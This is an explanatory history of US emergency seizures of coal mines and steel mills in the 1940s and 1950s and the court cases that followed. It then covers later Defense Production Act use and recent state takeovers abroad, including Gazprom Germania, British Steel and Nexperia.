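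Truman ordered the seizure of the mines on May 21. The new secretary of the interior, Julius Krug, took over about 2,200 of them, according to the Justice Department (1947). Truman's order told Krug to leave the managers in place where possible, but it also let him negotiate with the union and apply to a federal wage board for changes in the terms of employment. The owners had no seat in these talks. Krug and Lewis signed an agreement at the White House eight days later, and the strike ended. Its main terms were these:

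- **Pay.** Miners received another $1.85 a day, and their annual vacation payment rose from $75 to $100.
- **Welfare and retirement fund.** The mines would pay 5 cents for every ton of coal. The government and the union would each choose one trustee, and those two would choose a third.
- **Medical and hospital fund.** Companies had been deducting money from miners' wages for medical care and spending it themselves. Trustees chosen by the union would now control it.
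- **Safety.** The federal Bureau of Mines would write a safety code, which Congress had never given it the power to enforce. The government could discipline or replace a manager who broke the code. The union got its committees, though the government could limit a committee's powers if it misused them.

The owners protested the next day that the agreement was unfair and would ruin the industry. But Krug had given Lewis much less money than Lewis wanted. By February 1947 the welfare fund had collected $13.5 million, which suggests an annual income of perhaps a third of the original demand. Nobody had yet appointed the trustees, so the money was still in a New York bank.

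### Whose employees were the miners?

In October 1946 Lewis asked to reopen the Krug–Lewis agreement. The owners' 1945 contract had let either side call a conference and, 15 days after it began, give five days' notice to end the contract. Lewis argued that the Krug–Lewis agreement had kept this clause. The government replied that the agreement lasted as long as it held the mines. Krug called the government "only the interim custodian" and told Lewis to take his demands to the owners. Lewis refused to bargain with people who had not signed the agreement, and gave notice that it would end at midnight on November 20.

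On November 18 Judge T. Alan Goldsborough, of the federal district court in Washington, ordered the union to suspend the notice and not to encourage a strike. The miners walked out anyway. The government cut passenger service on coal-burning trains by a quarter, and some cities dimmed their lights. On December 4 Goldsborough fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million for contempt of court. The union's fine was $250,000 for each of 14 days of disobedience, according to a passage from the case quoted by National History Day. The government did not ask for a prison term. Papers Past's *Heavily Fined* reports that its lawyer said jailing Lewis could "accomplish nothing" at that point. Lewis ended the strike three days later.

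The union's appeal depended on the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which barred federal courts from issuing most injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) in labor disputes. If the miners still worked for the owners, the Act barred Goldsborough's order.

In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Norris-LaGuardia Act did not protect the government's own employees from an injunction. It reasoned that a general law does not restrict the government unless Congress clearly says so, and that the act described disputes between private "persons". It also held that the miners had become government employees, at least for the purposes of the case, because Congress had meant a seized mine to be treated for purposes of production as if the government owned it, and because the government had negotiated the miners' contract without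 the mine owners.

The union pointed out that the same private managers were running the mines. The Court answered that the government could remove them and so had ultimate control. The union also cited government regulations under which the companies kept the profits, bore the losses and paid the taxes. The Court thought this had little bearing on who employed the miners, and it declined to say whether the regulations were valid.

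Justice Felix Frankfurter disagreed about the act. He wrote that the government was "running" the mines only in a colloquial sense and was not an employer as the owners had been. His description fits daily life in the mines better, but Lewis had weakened his own case by telling Krug that his members were "400,000 men who now serve the Government of the United States."

Frankfurter still voted to uphold the convictions, because he thought a union had to obey a court order while judges decided whether the order was lawful. In all, seven justices upheld them. The Court reduced the union's fine to $700,000, with another $2.8 million due if the union did not withdraw its notice. Lewis withdrew the notice on March 19.

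### The explosion at Centralia

On March 25, 1947, less than three weeks after the ruling, a dust explosion killed 111 of the 142 men working in a government-held mine at Centralia, Illinois. State and federal inspectors had already reported dangerous conditions there. Lewis accused Krug of criminal negligence. Citing Bureau of Mines figures, he said 1,723 inspections since the previous July had found 46,521 violations of the safety code, an average of 27 per inspection. Only two mines had complied fully.

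Krug closed 518 mines on April 3 and required the managers of the other 2,013 to review their safety before reopening. A spokesman for the Illinois owners blamed the six-day week, saying it left too little time for maintenance. That may explain part of the problem, and the government had wanted as much coal as possible. The government had signed a contract taking responsibility for safety, but it relied on the owners' managers to carry it out and closed mines on a large scale only after the explosion.

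### How the owners inherited the fund

The Krug–Lewis agreement applied only while the government held the mines, and the owners could have dropped its terms afterwards. But many stopped resisting long before the government returned the mines. Hard-coal owners, whose miners were also on strike, agreed to a similar contract with a welfare fund within days, according to the Press' *Mine Dispute Ended* (1946). In September 1946 the northern soft-coal owners told the government they would accept the cost of the fund for the sake of harmony. The southern owners still objected to the fund and the safety code.

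The government's authority to hold the mines ran out on June 30, 1947. According to National History Day, the contract the owners signed that year adopted the fund and the safety code. A March 1950 agreement, reported by Papers Past, supports this account. The owners agreed to raise their payments to the union's funds from 20 to 30 cents a ton. The new rate was six times what the government had set.

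The union might have won a fund without the seizure, since it was powerful and Lewis claimed that nearly two million workers in other industries already had one. But in May 1946 the owners had refused even to let an arbitrator consider a fund. A year later, the miners were used to having one and could strike nationwide to keep it. That bargaining power is probably why the fund lasted, whereas many owners of individual plants dropped the membership rules that the government had introduced.

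Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck, thought seizure had made both sides less responsible for reaching an agreement. The southern owners, for example, preferred to wait for the courts and a new Congress. In her view the federal administrator had become a kind of chief personnel manager for the industry, while the owners kept control of everything else.

### The $2,241 question

The Pewee Coal Company had an operating loss of $36,128.96 while the government held its mine from May 1 to October 12, 1943, and it sued for the whole amount. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, about 6 percent, for the part of the loss that came from paying higher wages on the War Labor Board's recommendation. Pewee accepted the award, but the government appealed, probably because it had held thousands of other mines.

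In the United Mine Workers case, the government had insisted that it really was in possession of the mines. Now it argued that a similar seizure had taken nothing from the owner. The Supreme Court refused to treat the flags and signs as a pretense. All nine justices agreed in 1951 that the government had taken Pewee's property, so the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation applied. They disagreed about what compensation meant for a business that was losing money:

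| Opinion | Justices | Who bears the loss of $36,128.96? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Black | 4 | The government, unless the owner had agreed otherwise |
| Stanley Reed | 1 | The government pays $2,241.26 and the company bears $33,887.70 |
| Harold Burton | 4 | The company |

Black reasoned that whoever operates a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the seizure. Reed feared that this would make the government pay for railroads and mines that had been losing money for years. He thought the government should cover only the losses it had caused, which included the higher wages Pewee had paid only because the government told it to. Burton found no evidence that the government had taken anything of value or cost the company money.

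Because Pewee had not appealed, only the $2,241.26 was at stake, and Black's group and Reed agreed that the government owed it. Reed's vote decided the case, so the ruling firmly established only that a government that takes possession of a business must pay for the losses it causes. The 1946 regulations had tried to make the companies bear every loss, but after *Pewee* the government could not rely on such a rule unless the owners had agreed to it.

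## Truman's seizure of the steel mills, 1952

In 1946 President Harry Truman seized coal mines and railroads under wartime laws. By 1952 the law allowing the government to seize struck mines and factories had expired, and American troops were fighting in Korea. On April 8, hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without relying on any statute. The government held them for less than eight weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to take them.

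### Wages, prices and $12 a ton

Military spending and prices rose quickly after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. In January 1951 the government imposed nationwide wage and price controls under the Defense Production Act. The Office of Price Stabilization set maximum prices, and the Wage Stabilization Board, whose members came from unions, employers and the public, limited raises. Officials kept the two decisions separate because they feared a spiral in which raises would push up prices and higher prices would lead workers to demand more raises.

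From April 1951, the wage board could also recommend terms in labor disputes that threatened defense production, as the war labor boards had done in both world wars. Its recommendations were binding only if both sides had agreed in advance to accept them.

The steel companies wanted to know how much they could charge for steel before they offered workers a raise. The government would promise only the price increase required by the Capehart Amendment, a 1951 law that let companies raise prices to cover cost increases from before late July of that year. For steel, the allowed increase was just under $3 a ton.

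The steelworkers' contracts expired on December 31, 1951. The union made 22 proposals, according to an official account, *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952* (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953). It wanted 15 cents more an hour, with an extra half cent for each step up the job scale. It also wanted a union shop, in which every worker would have to join the union. The Robert H. Jackson Center gives the demand as 35 cents an hour, which probably includes benefits. The companies made no wage offer.

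On December 22 Truman referred the dispute to the wage board. He called each day of lost steel production "a day lost forever" (Truman Library, 1951). The union agreed to keep working while the board studied the case, and it postponed its strike several times.

The board announced its recommendations on March 20, 1952. Workers would get 12.5 cents an hour backdated to January 1, another 2.5 cents at the end of June and a final 2.5 cents the following January. They would also get paid holidays, higher pay for night shifts and a union shop. The board argued that steelworkers, who had last had a raise in December 1950, were only catching up with other industries. Its employer members voted against most of the package.

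The union accepted the terms, but the companies rejected them and said they would need to charge $12 more per ton of steel. Charles E. Wilson, the head of defense mobilization, also thought the raise was too large. He believed Truman had authorized him to offer the companies a bigger price increase, but Truman's staff then concluded that the board's terms fit the wage rules. Truman withdrew his support, and Wilson resigned.

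In early April the companies made their first wage offer, a raise of 9 cents an hour plus benefits worth just over 5 cents, with no union shop. The union refused to take less than the board had recommended. The government and the companies were much closer on prices in private than in public. Ellis Arnall, who ran the price office, secretly offered the companies an increase of $4.50 a ton, and they asked for at least $5.50.

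In his broadcast of April 8, Truman said that the steel companies were making a profit of $19.50 a ton and that the Wage Stabilization Board's terms would cost them $4 or $5 a ton (Truman Library, 1952). With the price increase of almost $3 a ton that the law guaranteed them, he said, they would still make $17 or $18, compared with about $11 before the Korean War. With the $12 increase they wanted, they would make $26 or $27.

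Truman did not say whether these profits were before or after tax, so they are hard to judge. Economists at the price office had privately reached a similar conclusion, estimating that the companies could absorb as much as 40 cents an hour without raising prices. Arnall's secret offer suggests that the administration was nevertheless willing to make some concession to get a settlement.

### Why Truman acted without a statute

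The most obvious alternative to seizure was the Taft–Hartley Act, which Congress had passed in 1947 over Truman's veto. If a strike would endanger the nation's health or safety, the president could ask a court to forbid it for up to 80 days. But a board of inquiry first had to report on the dispute. Truman said this would take a week or two, with the mills closed in the meantime. He added that the union had already put off its strike for 99 days, longer than a court could have required.

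He also thought an injunction would be unfair because steelworkers would have to keep working at their old wages, and the companies would have a strong incentive to delay a settlement. Unions hated the act, and Truman was probably reluctant to use it against a union that had accepted the government's own terms.

The argument about timing is less convincing. Truman could have appointed a board of inquiry in March, when the companies rejected the recommendations, instead of waiting until the night of the strike. That December he used the act against strikers at a locomotive company's plant in Dunkirk, New York, that made pipe for the atomic weapons program. The board of inquiry reported in eight days, and a court ordered the strikers back the next day. A nine-day shutdown of the steel industry would have been serious, but the strike that eventually came lasted more than seven weeks. An injunction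 might not have worked, though. Truman told Congress that one had failed to reopen the coal mines in 1950.

Truman's lawyers also considered the Selective Service Act of 1948, which let the president seize a plant that failed to fill a defense order. They worried that the act did not mention strikes. The government also usually bought steel indirectly, by ordering tanks and shells from manufacturers who bought the steel from the mills.

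Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought the government could have solved this problem by placing its own orders for steel and having the mills ship it to the weapons makers. He noted in his opinion that in September 1918 the War Department had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enameling company and seized its plant the same day. The Defense Production Act also let the government condemn property through the courts, but Truman's lawyers called that process "much too cumbersome" for a crisis.

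The administration hurried because it believed the armed forces had almost no steel in reserve. Advisers told Truman that some kinds of ammunition were already scarce in Korea and that even a ten-day strike would endanger the war effort. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett later swore in court that 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military products. Ammunition took 35 percent of the supply of another type of steel, and four-fifths of that ammunition was going to Korea.

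Most of Truman's advisers therefore favored a seizure based on the president's own constitutional powers. They had some earlier examples to follow, such as Franklin Roosevelt's takeover of North American Aviation in 1941, and they expected a seizure to work immediately.

### The government takes the mills

Truman spoke at 10:30 p.m. on April 8 and accused the companies of "recklessly forcing a shutdown". He ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills at midnight. Sawyer appointed each company's president as its operating manager for the United States. The companies kept collecting money, paying bills and, unless Sawyer objected, distributing dividends in their own names. The union called off its strike, but some mills had already begun to shut down and took time to recover.

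Sawyer had the power to set wages and working conditions. In 1946 the government had ended a coal strike by signing its own contract with the miners, and the steel companies had reason to fear that Sawyer would do the same with the steelworkers.

The next day Truman told Congress that he found government operation "thoroughly distasteful" but that it was the "least undesirable" choice he had, and he invited Congress to choose another course if it preferred one (Truman Library, 1952). He wrote again twelve days later. Congress did not act on either message.

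Lawyers for two of the companies reached a judge's door 27 minutes after Truman's broadcast ended. The next day, Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, replied in a nationally broadcast speech that attacked the seizure and the union. The companies then bought full-page newspaper advertisements and printed tens of thousands of pamphlets.

Most of the press sided with the steel companies. The *New York Daily News* ran the headline "Truman Does a Hitler". The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) reports that the magazine's editors called the seizure "a flight into pseudo dictatorship". Some members of Congress called for Truman's impeachment, and others introduced bills to withhold the money for running the mills.

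Holmes Baldridge, an assistant attorney general, made matters worse for the government when he defended the seizure before Judge David Pine in late April. He argued that courts could not restrain the president or enforce any limits on his emergency powers. The government's brief also denied that the Constitution limited the president's power "to meet all emergencies". Newspapers and members of Congress were appalled, and Truman had to disown the argument. A narrower claim might have been enough to defend a temporary seizure that Congress was free to end.

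Pine ruled on April 29 that the seizure was illegal, and the steelworkers walked out at once. The next day an appeals court suspended his order by five votes to four, and the union went back to work on May 2 at Truman's request.

Truman then brought the two sides to the White House and warned that he would order a raise himself if they did not settle. They had reached a tentative agreement when they learned that the Supreme Court had taken the case and forbidden any change in wages until it ruled. The companies withdrew from the deal because they no longer had to fear a labor contract imposed by the government and had a good chance of getting their mills back.

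### The Supreme Court's ruling

On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes. Black rejected the argument that commanding the armed forces gave Truman authority over factories at home. He also wrote that Congress could have authorized the same seizure, but that the president's duty to carry out the laws did not allow him to make that policy himself.

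Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but proposed a more flexible, three-category test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. Power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and a court can uphold such an action only by finding that Congress had no right to control the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had not followed them. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* traces the test's influence on rulings from the Nixon era to the War on Terror.

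### Seven weeks without steel

The government returned the mills that afternoon, and about 560,000 workers went on strike. Talks resumed within days. By June 9 the companies had raised their wage offer to an average of 16 cents an hour by their own calculation, or 13.3 cents by the union's. The companies still refused a union shop.

On June 10 Truman asked Congress for a law letting him seize the mills again. He proposed special boards to decide what the owners and the workers should receive while the government was in control. He thought both sides would have a reason to settle, because neither could be sure of getting what it wanted from a board. The Senate rejected the plan by 47 votes to 32. It then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft–Hartley Act (note to his speech, Truman Library, 1952), but he did not use it.

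Congress had also lost patience with the wage board. When it renewed the Defense Production Act that summer, it replaced the board with one that had no power to recommend settlements.

The six largest companies made the union shop the main issue. Bethlehem Steel reached a tentative agreement with the union on June 23 but backed out under pressure from the others, and on July 3 all the companies whose workers were still on strike pledged not to accept a union shop. Their position weakened as smaller steelmakers signed contracts.

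The government was also preparing another seizure. In mid-June it began ordering steel directly from the mills, which removed one of the legal objections to using the Selective Service Act. On July 19 the *New York Times* reported that Truman was expected to act within a week.

On July 24 Truman summoned Benjamin Fairless, the head of U.S. Steel, and Philip Murray, the union's president, to the White House and told them to settle. They agreed on terms that afternoon:

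| | Wage board, March | Companies, April | Companies, June | Settlement, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly raise | 17.5 cents, in three steps | 9 cents | 16 cents (union's count: 13.3) | 16 cents |
| Backdated to | January 1, for the first step | March 1 | April 1 | March 1 |
| Benefits, per hour | More than 8 cents | Just over 5 cents | – | Just over 5 cents |
| Union membership | Union shop | No union shop | No change | New workers had to apply but could withdraw within a month |

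At the same time, the government let the companies raise steel prices by an average of $5.65 a ton. This was less than half of the $12 they had publicly demanded, but almost twice what the Capehart Amendment required and close to the $5.50 they had privately asked for in April. An agreement on prices had therefore been within reach before the seizure, though the companies and the union were still far apart on wages and the union shop.

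Both sides had reason to regret that the talks in May had failed. By the companies' count, the final raise was no larger than the one they had offered on June 9. In the six weeks after that offer, the union gained an earlier starting date for the raise and a weak form of the union shop. Its members had lost seven weeks' pay.

### Was Truman's warning right?

The strike reduced steel production by more than 19 million tons, about 90 percent of two months' output. It accounted for roughly 24 million of the 59 million working days that Americans lost to strikes in 1952. Manufacturers and other employers that depended on steel had laid off about half a million people by late July.

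In April Truman had predicted more specifically that if steel production stopped, the country would have to stop making the shells and bombs that were going directly to troops in Korea. Lovett gave the courts a similar warning under oath. The companies did not dispute the government's sworn statements, so no court tested whether they were true. The three dissenting justices relied heavily on those statements.

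Some people doubted the warning even before the long strike began. The stoppages in April and May had cut production by about 2.5 million tons, but TIME's *STEEL* reported that some kinds of steel were still so plentiful that sellers could not find buyers and middlemen were cutting their prices. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a surplus of ordinary steel would not help a factory that needed a particular alloy for shells.

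Truman soon gave his critics a better argument. Eight days into the strike, he told Congress that the companies and the union had promised to cooperate on supplies for the troops, and that the country "should be able to meet our most critical military needs". He still worried about defense plants, atomic energy and equipment for allies, but these dangers were less immediate than the one he had described in April.

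The shortages did come. By June 17, factories that made tanks, military trucks, bazooka rockets and mortar shells had closed or cut their shifts. On July 22 the Army shut its largest shell-making plant for lack of steel. Herlihy and colleagues report that Lovett by then described the defense program as "grinding to a halt".

The government had also tried to delay the damage. Within four days of the walkout, it began refusing steel to makers of consumer goods, and on June 10 it banned exports. Later that month, some union members went back to work to finish steel for urgent military orders. Truman had not mentioned any of these measures in April. They suggest that the country could have survived a short strike without a seizure, though only by putting military orders ahead of all others.

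Truman was therefore wrong about how quickly a strike would affect munitions, but right that a long one would. Whether the strike harmed soldiers is harder to establish. The official strike report describes cuts in production at home and does not mention troops running out of ammunition, although a report on labor disputes might not have covered that. Some ammunition was scarce before the strike, so later shortages would be difficult to blame on the mills alone. The effects continued after the settlement, because the mills needed about three weeks to clean and relight their furnaces, and new steel took about four weeks to reach manufacturers.

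## Emergency takeovers since 1952

In June 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Congress let the government's requisition powers under the Defense Production Act expire. No president since Truman has seized an industry to keep it running through a strike. Later presidents have relied on orders and money instead. The recent takeovers most like the older ones happened in Europe.

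### What Congress kept

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 with seven parts, called titles. Testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress, dates the end of four of them:

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | In force |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force |
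| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information gathering, agreements with industry | In force |

According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Title II had let the president requisition equipment and supplies for making defense goods. From 1951, it also let the president take land and buildings by condemnation.

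Some older seizure powers remain in other laws. The Selective Service Act, which Truman's lawyers considered using in 1952, still lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. Other statutes let the government control transport systems in wartime, and communications networks in wartime and some other emergencies. None of these laws gives the government a general power to take over companies.

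Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act that can compel a company to act. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), defense agencies regularly use its priority power to move their orders ahead of other customers'. The paper contrasts this with the president's more drastic powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

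It is unclear whether the government can order a company to make something it has never made. Federal regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can override this. Some agencies claim that the government does have this power. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have to grant it clearly. The question became pressing in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

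Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government support industry with money. In October 2026 the government put some of the act's funds into a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

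Title VII lets the government demand information from companies, and gives them a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under an approved agreement. The Railroads' War Board asked the attorney general for that kind of protection in 1917 and did not get it.

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The authority lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush used the Selective Service Act and related laws to keep military orders moving. The authority lapsed again in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not put priority ratings on new contracts during that gap, though they could arguably keep placing orders under some existing ones.

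On September 2, 2026, the president signed a stopgap law that moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11. A House committee had voted 41–0 in April for a longer renewal, to September 2031, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the House bill would also limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president can now use that power without such a declaration, but must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

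### Ventilators from a car company

In March 2020, as COVID-19 patients filled hospitals, American officials feared the country would run out of ventilators. General Motors had never made one, but it had already begun working with Ventec, a small ventilator company, to build Ventec's machines at a GM parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

On March 27 President Donald Trump accused GM of "wasting time" and told his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. The health department announced the contract on April 8. GM would supply 30,000 ventilators by the end of August for $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each.

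GM's own managers ran the plant throughout, and the company finished the ventilator order around the deadline. By then doctors needed far fewer ventilators than officials had feared, and many of them went into the national stockpile.

The order probably helped GM get parts ahead of other customers, but GM had started the project voluntarily, so the order was not responsible for all of it. The case therefore did not settle whether the government can force a company into an unfamiliar business. Ventec also gave GM a working design and people who knew how to build it, help that many American aircraft makers lacked in 1917.

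### Germany, Ukraine and Britain

Gazprom Germania was the German arm of Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company. It supplied gas to German customers and controlled about a fifth of Germany's gas storage. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom gave up the company. An obscure Russian buyer acquired control and ordered its liquidation without the approval German law required.

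On April 4 Germany's economics ministry used the country's foreign trade law to appoint the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, as the company's trustee. The agency received the shareholders' voting rights. It put an energy executive, Egbert Laege, in charge, and most of the staff stayed.

Germany now controlled the company but not the Russian gas it had contracts to buy. On May 11 Russia banned dealings with Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, so the company had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices. The government lent it billions of euros and renamed it SEFE. The trusteeship had begun as a temporary measure, but the company could not survive such large losses without a new owner, so the government nationalized it in November 2022. The European Commission approved €6.3 billion of new capital on condition that Germany reduce its holding to a minority by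 the end of 2028.

Ukraine took over five companies in November 2022 to supply its army. They were the oil producer Ukrnafta, the refiner Ukrtatnafta, the engine maker Motor Sich, the truck maker AvtoKrAZ and the transformer maker Zaporizhtransformator. The government acted under a martial law statute that allows it to take property for defense. It transferred the companies' shares to the defense ministry, and officials promised to return the shares or pay for them after martial law ended.

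At Ukrnafta and Ukrtatnafta the government replaced the managers with a team under Serhii Koretskyi, who had run a chain of filling stations. The state already owned just over half of Ukrnafta, but the businessman Ihor Kolomoisky had long had great influence over its management. The takeover therefore changed Ukrnafta's control more than its ownership, and the state still controlled the company at the end of 2025. Chinese investors had bought most of Motor Sich's shares before the war. Ukraine had blocked them from taking control, and by the time of the takeover they had begun an arbitration claim for billions of dollars.

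Britain acted to stop two blast furnaces from going cold at British Steel's Scunthorpe works, the last plant in the country that made steel from iron ore. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing about £700,000 a day and rejected a government offer of £500 million. In April 2025 ministers concluded that Jingye was no longer buying enough raw materials to keep the furnaces running. Uncontrolled cooling can make a furnace extremely expensive to restart.

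Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, 2025, and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. The act lets ministers give orders to a steel company and carry them out themselves if it disobeys. Officials went to Scunthorpe, British managers took over from Jingye's, and the government paid for coal and iron ore. The furnaces kept running, at a continuing cost to taxpayers. Jingye still owned the shares at the end of the year. The act has no expiry date and, unlike the American law of 1943, sets no deadline for returning a plant.

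### Nexperia's Dutch head office

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, in enormous quantities. A car contains hundreds of them. The company is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group. Before the dispute, its factories in Hamburg and Manchester made wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips. Most of the wafers then went to Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut them into individual chips, then packaged and tested the chips.

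On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which Parliament had passed to secure essential supplies in an emergency. No government had used it before. Karremans said he had found serious failures of governance at Nexperia and feared that its technology and production capacity would leave Europe. His one-year order barred the company from moving assets, technology or operations, or replacing senior staff, without his permission, but it did not put the state in charge of the business.

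On October 1, Nexperia's own European executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to remove the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's founder. The court suspended Zhang the same day. Nexperia's finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive. The court later put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian and added an outside director with a deciding vote. Wingtech still owned the shares but lost the power that normally comes with them.

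The judges had evidence that Zhang had a conflict of interest. He had pressed Nexperia to order about $200 million of wafers from a Chinese company he controlled, although Nexperia needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. Wingtech denied wrongdoing and blamed American pressure. Court papers gave some support to the claim of American pressure. They show that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US trade restrictions on Wingtech. Karremans denied acting for Washington. Both explanations could be true, since the American restrictions gave Nexperia's managers a reason to distance the company from Wingtech even if their complaints about Zhang were justified.

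China responded on October 4 by banning exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers instead of the head office. In late October the head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit had not paid for them.

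The company's European half could now package only a minority of its wafers, and the packaging lines in Dongguan were running out of wafers. The chips were cheap, but carmakers could not switch suppliers quickly because they must test a substitute before using it. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other manufacturers and parts suppliers warned that they might have to stop too.

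The Dutch government gave way to the pressure. China began to exempt some civilian exports in November, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping. On November 19, seven weeks after issuing his order, Karremans suspended it as a sign of goodwill. Wingtech did not regain control of the company, because the court's separate measures remained in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang out.

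The two halves of Nexperia then became more separate. The Chinese unit had started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 the Dongguan plant was operating again. *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reported that the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed in July to encourage the companies to settle. A Chinese court nevertheless froze about $318 million in Nexperia assets at Wingtech's request. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

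On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and told it to withdraw certain claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Penalties for disobedience could reach €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reported that Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent since the start of the year.

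The court-appointed officials now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says the officials proposed splitting off the Chinese operations.

The Dutch intervention may have kept the European factories and their technology in Europe, though nobody can show how much Zhang would have moved. It also gave the Chinese unit a reason to learn to operate without European wafers. Dutch authorities could decide who voted Nexperia's shares and who sat on its board, but they had no power over the workers, machines and export permits in Dongguan. By contrast, when the US government seized the railroads in 1917, nearly everything it needed to run them was inside the country.

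### Buying shares instead

The US government has recently gained influence over companies by buying stakes in them. In August 2025 it bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, about $20.50 a share. That gave it 9.9 percent of the company and made it the largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel. By November 2026 it held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026).

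The administration says taxpayers who help finance a company should share in its gains. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in 2025 that the government should get shares for money it would otherwise have given to Intel. Officials also want to secure American supplies of chips and minerals. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements used in magnets, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The Pentagon used Title III of the Defense Production Act, which allows several kinds of financial support but does not mention buying shares.

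Klaassen calls these purchases bids for control with no exit strategy, unlike earlier bailouts. The Treasury took a stake in General Motors in 2009 to rescue it and sold its last shares in 2013. Intel had serious problems in 2025 but was not bankrupt, so the government's job there has no obvious end.

The charge that the government wants control fits some deals better than others. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that carries special veto rights. R Street, a free-market think tank, reports that the administration used this share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That intervention depended on special rights that ordinary shareholders do not have, although R Street treats golden shares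 and ordinary minority stakes as much the same danger.

R Street's better example is Renault. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker from 15 to almost 20 percent. It used the extra votes to defeat a board proposal that would have denied double voting rights to long-term shareholders, including the state. A government with a modest stake can thus buy more shares when it wants to win a particular vote.

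Congress has begun to consider limits on government stakes in private companies. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would keep any stake bought under the act below 15 percent of a company's shares. Officials would have to show that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and sell the stake as soon as commercially feasible. A Senate panel has proposed an oversight board and regular briefings for the Pentagon's investments (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The House bill would cover only purchases made under the Defense Production Act, so it would not force the government to sell its Intel shares.

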